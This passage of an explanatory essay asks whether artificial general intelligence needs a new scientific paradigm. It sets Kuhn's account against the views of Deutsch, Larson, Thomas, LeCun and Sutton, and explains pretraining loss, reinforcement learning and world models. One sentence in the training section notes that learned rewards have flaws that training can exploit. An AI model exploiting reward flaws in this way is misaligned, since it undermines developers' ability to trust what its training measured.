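# Whether machine intelligence requires new scientific paradigms, and what software progress says about its feasibility

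## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical machine intelligence that would match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. Researchers have argued about how to build it since the 1950s. Large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, have made the argument more specific. Some researchers expect the methods behind these models to produce AGI with more computing power and ordinary improvements. Others think the field needs a new paradigm, an idea as fundamental as those that founded it. A related argument is that AGI must be feasible because AI software is improving so quickly.

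"General intelligence", "paradigm" and "feasible" each have several meanings, and much of the dispute comes from people using them differently. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks, but notes that writers also use the term for economic upheaval, a technological singularity and science-fiction scenarios. One collection Nguyen cites contains about seventy definitions of "intelligence" alone. These differences greatly affect how people judge actual systems. Researchers who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 thought it could reasonably be considered an early, incomplete AGI, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun said in 2024 that current systems were not as smart as a household cat. Nguyen interprets the researchers as judging breadth of performance and LeCun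 as judging reasoning and planning.

The definition above is demanding because of the words "including the learning of new ones." According to Nguyen, current systems cannot do long-horizon continual learning, which means adapting to new data over time without expensive retraining. Two people could therefore agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it is general.

### How a current model is made

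A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units, and deep learning means training networks with many layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Training also determines which features the network detects, so engineers do not specify them. As Dhar (2024) explains in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, the early layers of a vision network may come to detect lines, curves and colours, which later layers combine into windows, doors and street signs.

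Most language models use a transformer, a kind of network introduced in 2017. It estimates how strongly each part of the input depends on every other part. Dhar illustrates the need for this with a chicken that didn't cross a road, either "because it was wet" or "because it was tired". Only the surrounding words show that "it" means the road in the first case and the chicken in the second.

Training starts with pretraining. The network reads a huge body of text and, at each point, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, since text that a model can predict well takes less space to store. Pretraining loss is the measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

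L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Such figures are comparable only when the test text is the same, and OpenAI's test text comes from its own code.

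Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Larger networks and longer training texts need more compute, and loss tends to fall in a regular way as training compute grows.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward can come from a second model trained on human preferences, which is how developers turned raw text predictors into polite chatbots. It can also come from a simple program. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the typical checks as whether the maths answer matches and whether the tests pass. Such a program takes little compute and is consistent, but it needs a task with a checkable answer. A learned reward covers open-ended tasks such as general helpfulness, but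 it is an approximation with flaws that training can exploit.

Large-scale training on checkable tasks also leads models to produce long chains of thought before the final answer and to solve hard problems much better, as *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes. These systems, called reasoning models, spend extra compute on each question at run time, with no change to their weights. None of this shows up in pretraining loss, which does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

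Current methods, then, are the whole recipe: a large pretrained network, reinforcement learning on top, and long reasoning and tools at run time.

### Kuhn's account of scientific change

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher, gave the word "paradigm" its present use in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything that a scientific community shares, including theories, instruments, techniques, values and even metaphysics. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a piece of work so impressive that others copy it, such as Newton's *Principia*. An exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and sets the standard for a good solution.

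Most research is what Kuhn called normal science, in which scientists solve puzzles within a paradigm and do not try to test it. They set aside or explain away results that do not fit (anomalies) if they can. When anomalies that undermine routine work accumulate, they can cause a widespread loss of confidence in the paradigm, which is a crisis. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm replaces the old one. No rule compels the choice between them, partly because their supporters may disagree about which problems a paradigm should solve. The new paradigm may also be unable to explain a phenomenon that the old one explained.

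The philosopher Margaret Masterman complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" in many ways. Kuhn added a postscript in 1970 to clarify the term, but people have used it even more loosely since.

### How far the account fits AI

Dhar applies the scheme to AI and finds four paradigms, each with its own exemplar. Expert systems, from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, stored human knowledge as if-then rules. Machine learning derived relationships from examples that people had labelled and described. Deep learning took in raw images, sound and text. The fourth paradigm rests on pretrained models whose knowledge transfers between tasks. Dhar calls it "general intelligence", which is a broad use of the term. A bottleneck preceded each change. Experts could not state all their rules, for instance, and later it became too laborious to craft features from raw data by hand. Dhar also finds something like Kuhn's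 losses, since deep learning is far better at perception than its predecessors but worse at explanation.

This history is reasonable, but the bottlenecks it describes are not quite anomalies. Expert systems were slow to build and broke easily as they grew, but nobody refuted them the way an observation refutes a theory of the planets. Dhar acknowledges using "paradigm" in a generic sense, to mean theories and methods that a community accepts to guide its inquiry.

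Partridge and Wilks saw the difficulty in 1986, in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?* The crisis they found in the AI of their day was about working methods. Conventional software engineers wanted a complete specification of the problem before programming began, and ideally a proof that the program met it. AI researchers worked by running a program, understanding what it did, debugging it and editing it again. Partridge and Wilks thought this looser method was right for problems such as natural language, which nobody can specify fully in advance, and that AI was suffering because its practitioners partly believed the engineers. They took the absence of disconfirming instances in this crisis as strong evidence that AI is engineering practice and not science. *Is AI special in regard to its methodology?* (Partridge, 1990) reports Needham's stronger view that AI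 resembles chemical engineering and should stop worrying about its foundations.

Nguyen adds that anomalies behave differently in AI because AI researchers, unlike astronomers, make the systems they study and use the same benchmarks to judge and improve them. A failure that might have troubled a physicist for decades becomes a target for the next round of training. So a single failure of a current model is weak evidence that the paradigm is in crisis, and much better evidence would be a failure that survives several generations of models, each built partly to remove it.

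It is also unclear how many paradigms AI has had. Kuhn expected a mature science to have one dominant paradigm. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025) stresses that he saw deep and frequent debate over legitimate methods as a mark of a field that had no paradigm yet. AI was in that state for much of its history, with one camp working on symbols and rules and another on neural networks. On a strict reading, deep learning may be the field's first paradigm rather than its third. Deep learning is also the change in AI that best fits Kuhn's account. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the shift from 2013, when supporters of deep learning founded their own conference, and notes that mainstream machine-learning researchers had largely failed to see it coming.

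### How new is a new paradigm?

In current technical writing, much smaller advances count as paradigms. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025) attributes paradigm shifts in AI and language processing to prompting large pretrained models. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with checkable rewards the "dominant paradigm" for one stage of training. If a paradigm can be that small, AGI will of course need a new one, and probably several. The claim that AGI needs a new paradigm is interesting only when the person making it says how much of the current approach must be replaced.

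Scott Alexander frames the question usefully in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten). He treats the history of the field as an evolutionary tree and asks what the most recent common ancestor of today's models and a future AGI would be. The more recent that ancestor is, the smaller the change AGI would require.

| Latest step in common | What AGI would keep | What it would replace |
|---|---|---|
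| Early neural networks (1950s and 1960s) | Layers of weighted units | Most of how today's networks learn |
| Deep learning (about 2010) | Many-layered networks that learn from raw data | The transformer and the language model |
| Transformer language models (2017) | The architecture and pretraining | The later stages of training |
| Reasoning models (2024) | The whole current recipe | Nothing basic |

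Alexander places LeCun on the second row, as someone who thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but will not be language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's direction, expects deep learning's insights to be combined with something else. His view fits the tree less well because it joins two branches, while LeCun's proposal starts a new one. Both would say that AGI needs a new paradigm, but they would mean different things by it.

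Reinforcement learning on reasoning is the hard case, and the argument for calling it a new paradigm is mostly about results. *CAPE* (2025) recounts how the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that reinforcement learning with simple rule-based rewards could induce reasoning without training on human preferences. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose weights anyone can download and estimated that their capability at a fixed pretraining loss still rises about half as fast as the overall frontier does (95% interval: 35% to 75%). So a lot of recent progress has come from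 outside pretraining.

Pachocki sees the same techniques as an extension. In his view, the various methods around a model are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that pretraining has already produced. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) includes both views in one paragraph. It calls reinforcement learning an "alternative paradigm", then cites evidence that the method may work less by adding new knowledge than by activating or rearranging abilities latent in the pretrained model.

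Reasoning models seem to be an extension of the existing paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, rather than a new one. They still use neural networks, the transformer and pretraining, no crisis preceded them, and the same laboratories carried on with the same instruments. The size of the gain cannot settle the question, because Kuhn did not define paradigms by how much they improve results. But the label matters for scoring predictions. Someone who said in 2022 that larger pretraining runs would not be enough by themselves can point to reasoning models as the missing piece, while someone who said that language models were a dead end cannot use them as support.

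### Three senses of feasible

"AGI is feasible" can mean that it is possible in principle, that known methods can reach it, or that someone will build it within a stated time. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the others.

The standard evidence that machine intelligence is possible in principle is the human brain. Alexander calls it a neural network that already qualifies as a general intelligence, and if one physical system can be generally intelligent, there is no obvious reason why another could not. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, rested on a similar conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. But brains did not come from predicting web text, so their existence doesn't show whether pretraining and reinforcement learning will produce anything comparable.

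Deep learning shows that a method can be known long before it becomes practical. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* notes that researchers had discussed deep networks for decades while most of the field thought them computationally impractical, a problem that graphics processors later solved. A researcher with a proof in 1970 that such networks could recognise photographs would still have been badly wrong to promise the result by 1980.

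Conversely, Alexander argues that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, the wait could be short, because large new ideas have arrived fairly often. His argument is a reason to expect AGI soon, but not a reason to think that current methods will suffice. On software progress, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That is the pace on one measure, and it helps predict when AGI will arrive only if there are already grounds to think that lower loss leads to it.

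### The three positions

Three positions recur in the debate. On the theory-first view, nobody can build general intelligence until someone explains what it is. On the missing-ingredient view, such a theory may not be necessary, but current methods lack at least one specific capacity that more scale will not supply. On the sufficiency view, current methods are enough, given more scale and ordinary improvements.

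## The view that a theory of intelligence must come first

The fullest statement of the theory-first view comes from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing. He made the case in a 2012 essay, "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. Deutsch thought that AGI research had made no progress in sixty years, and he blamed bad philosophy for it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

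1. Machines can be generally intelligent in principle, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain.
2. What makes people generally intelligent is their ability to create new explanations.
3. New explanations do not come from data. People guess them and then criticise the guesses.
4. Nobody knows how people do this.
5. Nobody can build a machine with this ability without first understanding it.

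If all of this is true, AGI has to wait for an advance in philosophy, however good today's kind of AI becomes. Deutsch compares people who hope otherwise to builders who expect a skyscraper to fly once it is tall enough, in a line that Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, quote with approval. (This is not the Gary Marcus mentioned earlier.)

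The wait for a theory of intelligence might be short. Humans can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, so Deutsch infers that this ability comes from the small genetic difference between them, and that a single idea may be all that is missing. A commenter in the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* replies that what humans gained may work only in combination with everything chimpanzees already have.

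### Why explanations would not come from data

Karl Popper, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, is the source of the claim that explanations do not come from data. He rejected induction, the step from particular observations to a general law. One black swan disproves the law that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. As Velthoven and Marcus stress, Popper also denied that white swans make the law more probable. He thought theories were guesses and that tests could only eliminate the bad ones.

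Deutsch's own examples are more persuasive than the swans. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) points out that nobody has visited the core of a star, and that the brain receives only electrical impulses from the eyes when someone looks at one. Yet people know that stars are powered by nuclear fusion. In the full version of "Creative Blocks", he recalls seeing thousands of calendar dates that began with "19" and not being surprised when they began with "20". He had an explanation of how calendars work, so he did not extrapolate from the earlier dates.

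Bayesian reasoning, the obvious modern rival to Popper's view, starts with a probability for each of several hypotheses and adjusts those probabilities as evidence arrives. Deutsch (2019) objects in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that this method can only fine-tune or choose among guesses that someone has already made. He also doubts that explanations have probabilities at all. In a passage that *The worldview of David Deutsch* quotes, he notes that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet together they contain a great deal of understanding.

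Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, backs this up with a result that Popper and David Miller published in 1983. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) − P(H) = P(H and E) × P(not E) / P(E) − P(H and not E)

The first term is support for what H shares with E, and the second term can only reduce the total. For example, if H is "two fair coins both land heads" and E is "the first coin lands heads", seeing E raises the probability of H from 1/4 to 1/2 but is no evidence about the second coin.

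However, the argument looks stronger with fair coins than with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, a single head raises the probability that the next toss is a head from 1/2 to 2/3. Most people would call that learning from experience. To deny it, Popper and Miller must rely on a disputed way of dividing a hypothesis into the part that evidence covers and the part that goes beyond it. Thomas acknowledges that Bayesians have replies, but these don't refute his more modest point that somebody has to think of a hypothesis before anyone can compare it with others.

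Several of Deutsch's critics in the online discussion offer Solomonoff induction as a formal answer even to this. It is a mathematical scheme that considers every computable hypothesis and gives the simpler ones more weight, so nobody has to invent hypotheses. But no computer can run it in full. When one critic said that creativity is just search, another participant answered that this was correct but unhelpful, like saying that dark matter is just physics. The hard part is finding good hypotheses in a reasonable time, and it isn't clear that this is a problem for philosophers rather than engineers.

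Pietsch, a philosopher of science, rejects the premise. He argues that language models successfully infer general laws from their training text by induction, since they write meaningful sentences that do not appear in it.

### What Deutsch's machine would have to do

Deutsch thinks nobody can specify an AGI by its outputs. If you listed the explanations you would accept from a program meant to explain dark matter, you would already have made the discovery yourself. His critics reply that you can test an answer without knowing it in advance. A program could check whether a proposed theory fits the existing data and predicts something new, which is much of what physicists do.

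By 2019 Deutsch was arguing that AGI would require new development methods as well as new theories. Developers would have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which rules out both pretraining and reinforcement learning. He argues that chess programs have improved by increasingly restricting their search to moves that serve a fixed goal, whereas an AGI could refuse to play, abandon a winning line for a more interesting one, or invent another game, because it would choose its own problems and revise its own objectives. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* quotes Deutsch as saying in a talk that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI."

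Deutsch's standard is much stricter than matching people at cognitive tasks. A system that did every job a scientist assigned it but never chose its own problems could satisfy most definitions of AGI without satisfying Deutsch's.

### Larson and the missing inference

Erik Larson, who works on natural language processing, reaches a similar conclusion from logic. The key term is abduction, which is inference from an observation to something that would explain it. Squishy Computer's *LLMs for theory-building* distinguishes it from the other two kinds of inference with a bag of beans:

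| Inference | What you know | What you conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans are from the bag, and they are white | Perhaps all the beans in the bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in the bag are white, and these beans are white | Perhaps these beans are from the bag |

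In *The End of Science?*, a chapter of his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson argues that current AI is inductive, and that induction is "provably distinct" from abduction and cannot lead to it. He says a generally intelligent machine would need abduction, the guessing from context that common sense depends on, and that nobody knows how to program it. He calls deep learning a dead end unless someone makes a fundamental discovery.

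The distinction is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Deduction is also distinct from induction, yet models that learned mainly by predicting text now help to write proofs that a computer can check. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes one such proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, from November 2026. Training a system statistically does not limit it to statistical inference. Such training may also produce a system that proposes an answer, looks for faults in it and tries again.

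"Abduction" also covers two different abilities. One is inferring the most plausible explanation of an observation, which is roughly how Jafari Siavoshani, Adim and colleagues (2026) use the word in their survey of language models. A doctor who diagnoses flu does this, as does the reasoner in the bean example, who only has to think of a bag that is already on the table. The other is inventing a new idea, such as curved spacetime. Tom Zahavy discusses this second ability in a position paper summarised in Gradient Flow's *What Comes After Language Models*. He argues that Newton's theory of gravity predicted so well that a system built to minimise prediction error would have gained little by replacing it. If its title is a fair summary, *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) shows that models have trouble with more ordinary abduction too, though a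 weakness on a test does not prove that no bridge exists.

### Thomas and the limits of observation

In an October 2025 paper, Thomas builds on Deutsch and Popper but tries to say exactly where current training falls short. He defines AGI as a non-biological system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without limit.

One of his arguments is about cause and effect. Two events, X and Y, might each happen on half of all days and match on nine days out of ten. If X causes Y, making X happen gives Y a 90% chance. If Y causes X, or some third thing causes both, making X happen leaves Y at 50%. Someone who only watches sees the same data in every case. No amount of passive observation alone is therefore enough to predict what an action will do, which is a standard result in the study of causation.

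The other argument is about which hypotheses a model can represent. For a fixed architecture, vocabulary and maximum text length, a language model can represent only a certain family of probability distributions over the next token. Training changes which distribution in this family the model represents, but never enlarges the family. Thomas calls an error "unreachable" if no distribution in the family can express the correction. He holds that general intelligence requires a system that detects when its hypotheses are inadequate and adds new variables and mechanisms on its own.

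I think the causal argument is correct but has a narrower reach than Thomas wants.

Training text contains many reports of experiments, so a model learns from other people's interventions, and a model that runs code also sees the results of its own. The argument about fixed families is weaker. A distribution over text covers everything people can write down, and Einstein's theory could be written with the same letters Newton had. A brain with a fixed anatomy also has a fixed range of possible states. Thomas's point about the lack of continual learning is stronger, but engineers might add that one capacity without a theory of intelligence.

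Thomas also explains why language models can seem to create knowledge when, in his view, they do not. The person in the conversation asks the probing questions, spots the errors, and keeps only the good answers. Thomas calls the result "borrowed intelligence". The idea is useful because it can be tested. If it is right, most of the apparent creativity should disappear when nobody is steering the model.

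### Evolution had no theory

The weakest step in Deutsch's argument is the claim that nobody can build this ability without understanding it. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of it. Deutsch answered in 2012 that an evolutionary algorithm would need a judge to pick out the programs that were closer to thinking, and that the judge would have to think too. As one online commenter noted, human evolution had no such judge. It selected for survival and reproduction, and intelligence still emerged.

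Deutsch returned to the question in 2019 and asked whether researchers could evolve AGIs from ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He replied that if the experiment succeeded, it would be the most immoral in history because of the suffering along the way, and that it might produce a culture that never progressed. These are reasons not to try it, but they don't show that it would fail, so they don't support the claim that a theory must come first.

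Another passage in the same essay is harder to reconcile with his position. Deutsch thinks creativity evolved because it let people imitate one another. He doubts that it evolved because innovation was useful, since early humans hardly innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. Copying someone making a fire, for example, requires guessing what each action is for. On this account, selection for imitation produced the ability to explain, and pretraining also rewards imitation, in this case of human text. The parallel is loose, since a model might copy surface patterns where a child must work out what an adult intends. Deutsch also maintained in 2019 that no AI could imitate in the human way. Still, he needs to explain why selection for imitation could produce this ability in evolution but training cannot.

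Thomas's definitions suggest a difference between evolution and training. He says evolution creates knowledge but not explanatory knowledge. Evolution also changed the brain's architecture, whereas training changes only a network's weights. That difference is real, although engineers do redesign the architecture between generations of models.

The evolution objection shows that a theory is unnecessary in principle, but evolution needed billions of years. The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights* predicts that AGI will be a very different kind of algorithm from a language model, but it also reports a commenter's updated version of the objection, which is that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning will select for creativity and agency. The commenter may be right, but reinforcement learning that powerful could require an impossible amount of compute.

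Trained networks are better evidence, because they already exist. Nobody wrote the rules a language model uses to translate a sentence or follow an argument, and nobody can fully explain how it does these things. These abilities show that people don't always need to understand an ability to build it, though they don't prove that explanatory creativity will arrive in the same way.

### Whether the defenders have changed their minds

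Larson has conceded the most. In *After AI* (2026), he accepts that AI has made a "quantum jump" in his own field, and that Anthropic's models answered the hard language questions his earlier book had presented as notorious challenges. He attributes the jump to enormous amounts of compute and text and to the attention mechanism, which he describes as a tweak. He finds this disappointing because researchers learned nothing interesting about how people think. But it counts against the theory-first view, because machines met challenges he had used to show the need for a new theory without one. Larson still holds to his underlying diagnosis, though. The publisher's summary of his next book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, written with Ng, still describes most leading models as relying on "statistical induction at scale".

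Deutsch had not changed his mind by December 2025, when he told Colwell (2025), in *David Deutsch*, that the field was "nowhere near" AGI and that large language models were not the way to get there. He compared people who see human thinking in these models to people who anthropomorphise their pets. The interview predates the AI results of 2026.

To his credit, however, Deutsch has said what would persuade him. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports a 2025 conversation in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, imagined a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose the problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Velthoven and Marcus leave less room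 for such a test, since they hold that even when an AI produces a literal explanation, it is up to the human user to recognise it as such.

Something resembling the test case appeared in November 2026, when Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, released an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, developed with GPT-6 Astra over about 400 million tokens. VentureBeat reports that the proposal covers gravity in empty space, recovers a known formula for the entropy of black holes, and remains unverified and contested. Even if the theory is right, a physicist worked on it throughout, so Thomas could call it borrowed intelligence and Deutsch could ask who chose the problem. To avoid both objections, a system would have to pick the problem itself and work without anyone sorting its good ideas from its bad ones.

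## The view that current methods lack a necessary ingredient

Most of the leading researchers who hold the missing-ingredient view have started companies to build what they think today's models lack. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call people who hold this view "paradigm shift advocates". They write that some advocates expect targeted innovations to produce AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, while others think it will take a more radical break and may not arrive until the 2050s or later.

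Critics of this view usually reply that a model will learn the missing ingredient from enough data, that engineers can add it as a tool, or that a machine can match people without it.

### Predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun proposes that the missing ingredient is a world model, which predicts how the world will change after an action. LeCun built the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images, in the late 1980s. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how he left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs. According to Smith (2025), the company aims to build systems that understand physics, have persistent memory and can plan.

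In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun explained that a world model makes planning possible. The model predicts the state that a sequence of actions would produce, and the system compares that state with its goal. It repeats this for many sequences and carries out the best one. A robot could work out that a glass would fall off the table without having to break one first. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs* reports his complaint that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions and so can't plan.

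LeCun thinks scale won't fix this, because text is much easier to predict than the physical world. The next token comes from a fixed list, so a network can give every candidate a probability. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. In a film of a car approaching a junction, a good model might predict whether the car will turn, but not how each leaf on the trees behind it will move. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports his July 2026 view that video generators hide this problem by inventing plausible details.

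His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It still consists of neural networks, but they never try to reproduce the pixels. An encoder turns what the system has seen, x, into a list of numbers s(x), and turns what happens next, y, into another list s(y). A predictor then receives s(x) and, if there is one, an action a. Training reduces the error

E = ‖ predictor(s(x), a) − s(y) ‖²

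Because the target is s(y) and not y itself, the encoder can drop information about the leaves and keep information about the car. But it could also produce the same numbers for every video, which would make the error zero and the model useless, so designers have to add something to the training that keeps the numbers informative.

LeCun says AMI's V-JEPA models can flag physically impossible events in a video, which is promising but far short of planning in an unfamiliar kitchen. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that May 2026 preprints from his own circle supported the JEPA training target but showed that current models are still brittle.

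He also argues that training data is plentiful. He estimates that the public text on the internet totals about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. If the child is awake for eleven hours a day, the visual data arrives at a little under two megabytes a second. But a byte of video carries less information than a byte of text, since each moment looks much like the one before, and children born blind grow up generally intelligent without any visual data.

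LeCun's favourite example is driving. In Seoul in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere and in all conditions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had discussed the same example in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever thinks evolution may have given people excellent vision, and is fairly sure that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. A teenager has also had about sixteen years of visual experience before those few hours of practice.

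LeCun's best-known argument against language models, from about 2023, was that their errors accumulate, because each token they generate depends on the earlier ones. Suppose every token has an independent probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. The algebra is correct, but the assumptions are wrong for reasoning models. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel describes a model that works on a maths problem, writes that its approach is mistaken and starts again. When a model can recover like this, a longer answer may be more reliable than a short one because it leaves room for checking.

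By October 2026 LeCun had accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he attributed to the predictable sequences in those subjects. That description doesn't fit a new proof well, because nobody could have predicted its text. A machine can, however, predict the effect of each step, because it has the rules. LeCun's concession matters because AI research is largely programming and mathematics, so language models could help to build the world models he says they lack.

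Others think language models already have world models. Patel argued in 2025 that a network could not imitate trillions of tokens of text without building one. LeCun's claim would be seriously weakened if a model that learned by predicting tokens, including tokens for images and movements, could learn an unfamiliar physical task as quickly as a teenager. If generative models planned as well as JEPA models given the same video and compute, world models would still matter, but researchers would not need his JEPA design to build them.

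### Learning that never stops

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, agrees that a machine needs a model of the world, but thinks it must keep learning that model for as long as it runs. He also thinks human text is the wrong place to start.

In September 2025 he told Patel that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen. Imitation also gives it no goal, so it gets no feedback in an ordinary conversation on whether it said the right thing. In reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever leads to reward. An agent that predicts events also soon gets feedback on whether it was right.

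Patel replied that models trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a machine can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of an action in the world. But he accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics. Current methods already include reinforcement learning, so his complaint about goals is a good one against pretraining alone but much weaker against the methods as a whole.

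His complaint about learning is harder to answer. A language model's weights normally stop changing once developers release it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, from 2026, Sutton and his former student Javed, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, explain why they think this limitation is fatal. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents, so no training set can cover everything an agent will meet. A new employee, for example, may know what the average client wants but still has to learn what these particular clients want.

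For the same reason, Sutton thinks relying on synthetic data is a big mistake. Javed gives the example of a drone that steers by echolocation, like a bat. Nobody could generate the right training data without first working out how such a drone should fly, but the drone could learn from its own flights. When the interviewer points out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed replies that engineers have to keep correcting those simulators by hand. He wants agents to learn their own simulators and correct them from experience.

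Developers can't just leave training switched on. When a network trains on a single new example, the update also changes weights that store older knowledge, and the network may get much worse at things it used to do well. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In its simplest form, training uses one step size for the whole network. Sutton wants a separate step size αᵢ for every weight wᵢ:

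wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ × ∂E/∂wᵢ

The last term is how steeply the error E changes with that weight. The system would learn the step sizes too. Most would become tiny, which would protect what those weights store, and a few would stay large enough for the system to learn something new.

He would combine this with continual backprop, which he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. A network starts with random weights, and ordinary training gradually reduces that variety. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and training then determines which are useful. Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. However, Javed doesn't think these methods can fix an existing model, because a network has to learn from the beginning how to learn. A full demonstration would therefore require training a large model from scratch.

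Sutton's complete agent has four parts. Perception summarises the current situation, a policy chooses an action, a transition model predicts what the action will lead to, and a value function estimates how much reward lies ahead. The value function allows the agent to learn long before the final result. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives an immediate reward r, it calculates

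δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V is the estimated value, and γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. If a chess program captures a piece, V goes up, δ is positive, and the program becomes more likely to make that kind of move again. It can learn this before the game ends.

Javed said that no system learns a model and then plans with it using abstractions it has discovered for itself. He and Sutton want machines that can plan with large concepts, such as taking a flight to another city, as well as small movements. Javed's claim is easier to defend than Sutton's broader one. Sutton said in 2026, with some hesitation, that the field had no instances of learning a model and then planning with it. This is too strong, because Google DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of each game it played and searched ahead in that model.

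The usual reply to Sutton is that language models do learn on the job, because they can use new information in their context (the text they are processing). Javed agrees that context changes a model's state, but thinks the weights need to change too. He mentions the code editor Cursor as an exception to fixed weights, because it updates the model behind its autocomplete feature with data about how people use it. Each update needs data from a great many users, so nobody can teach a personal copy something specific. But Cursor's updates suggest that engineers can add at least some continual learning to current methods.

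*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* accepts that continual learning might be a better approach, but calls it "a form of essentialism" to say that language models can never do one thing because they don't do another. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's approach.

A year-long trial could settle much of this. Researchers could give a model with fixed weights a real job, let it keep notes, and compare it at the end with a person who started on the same day. If the model had improved as much as the person, Sutton would be wrong that a model must change its weights to learn on the job as people do.

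### Learning from less

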